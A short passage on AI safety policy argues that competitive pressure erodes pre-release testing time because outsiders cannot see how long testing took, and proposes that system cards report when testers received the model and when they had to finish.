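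Standards for testing time are likely to slip because outsiders rarely see how long testing took. A company that publishes a full system card after a hurried week of tests may attract no complaints, so its rivals have little to gain from taking longer. If every system card gave the dates when testers first received the model and when they had to finish, journalists and rivals could compare testing times too.
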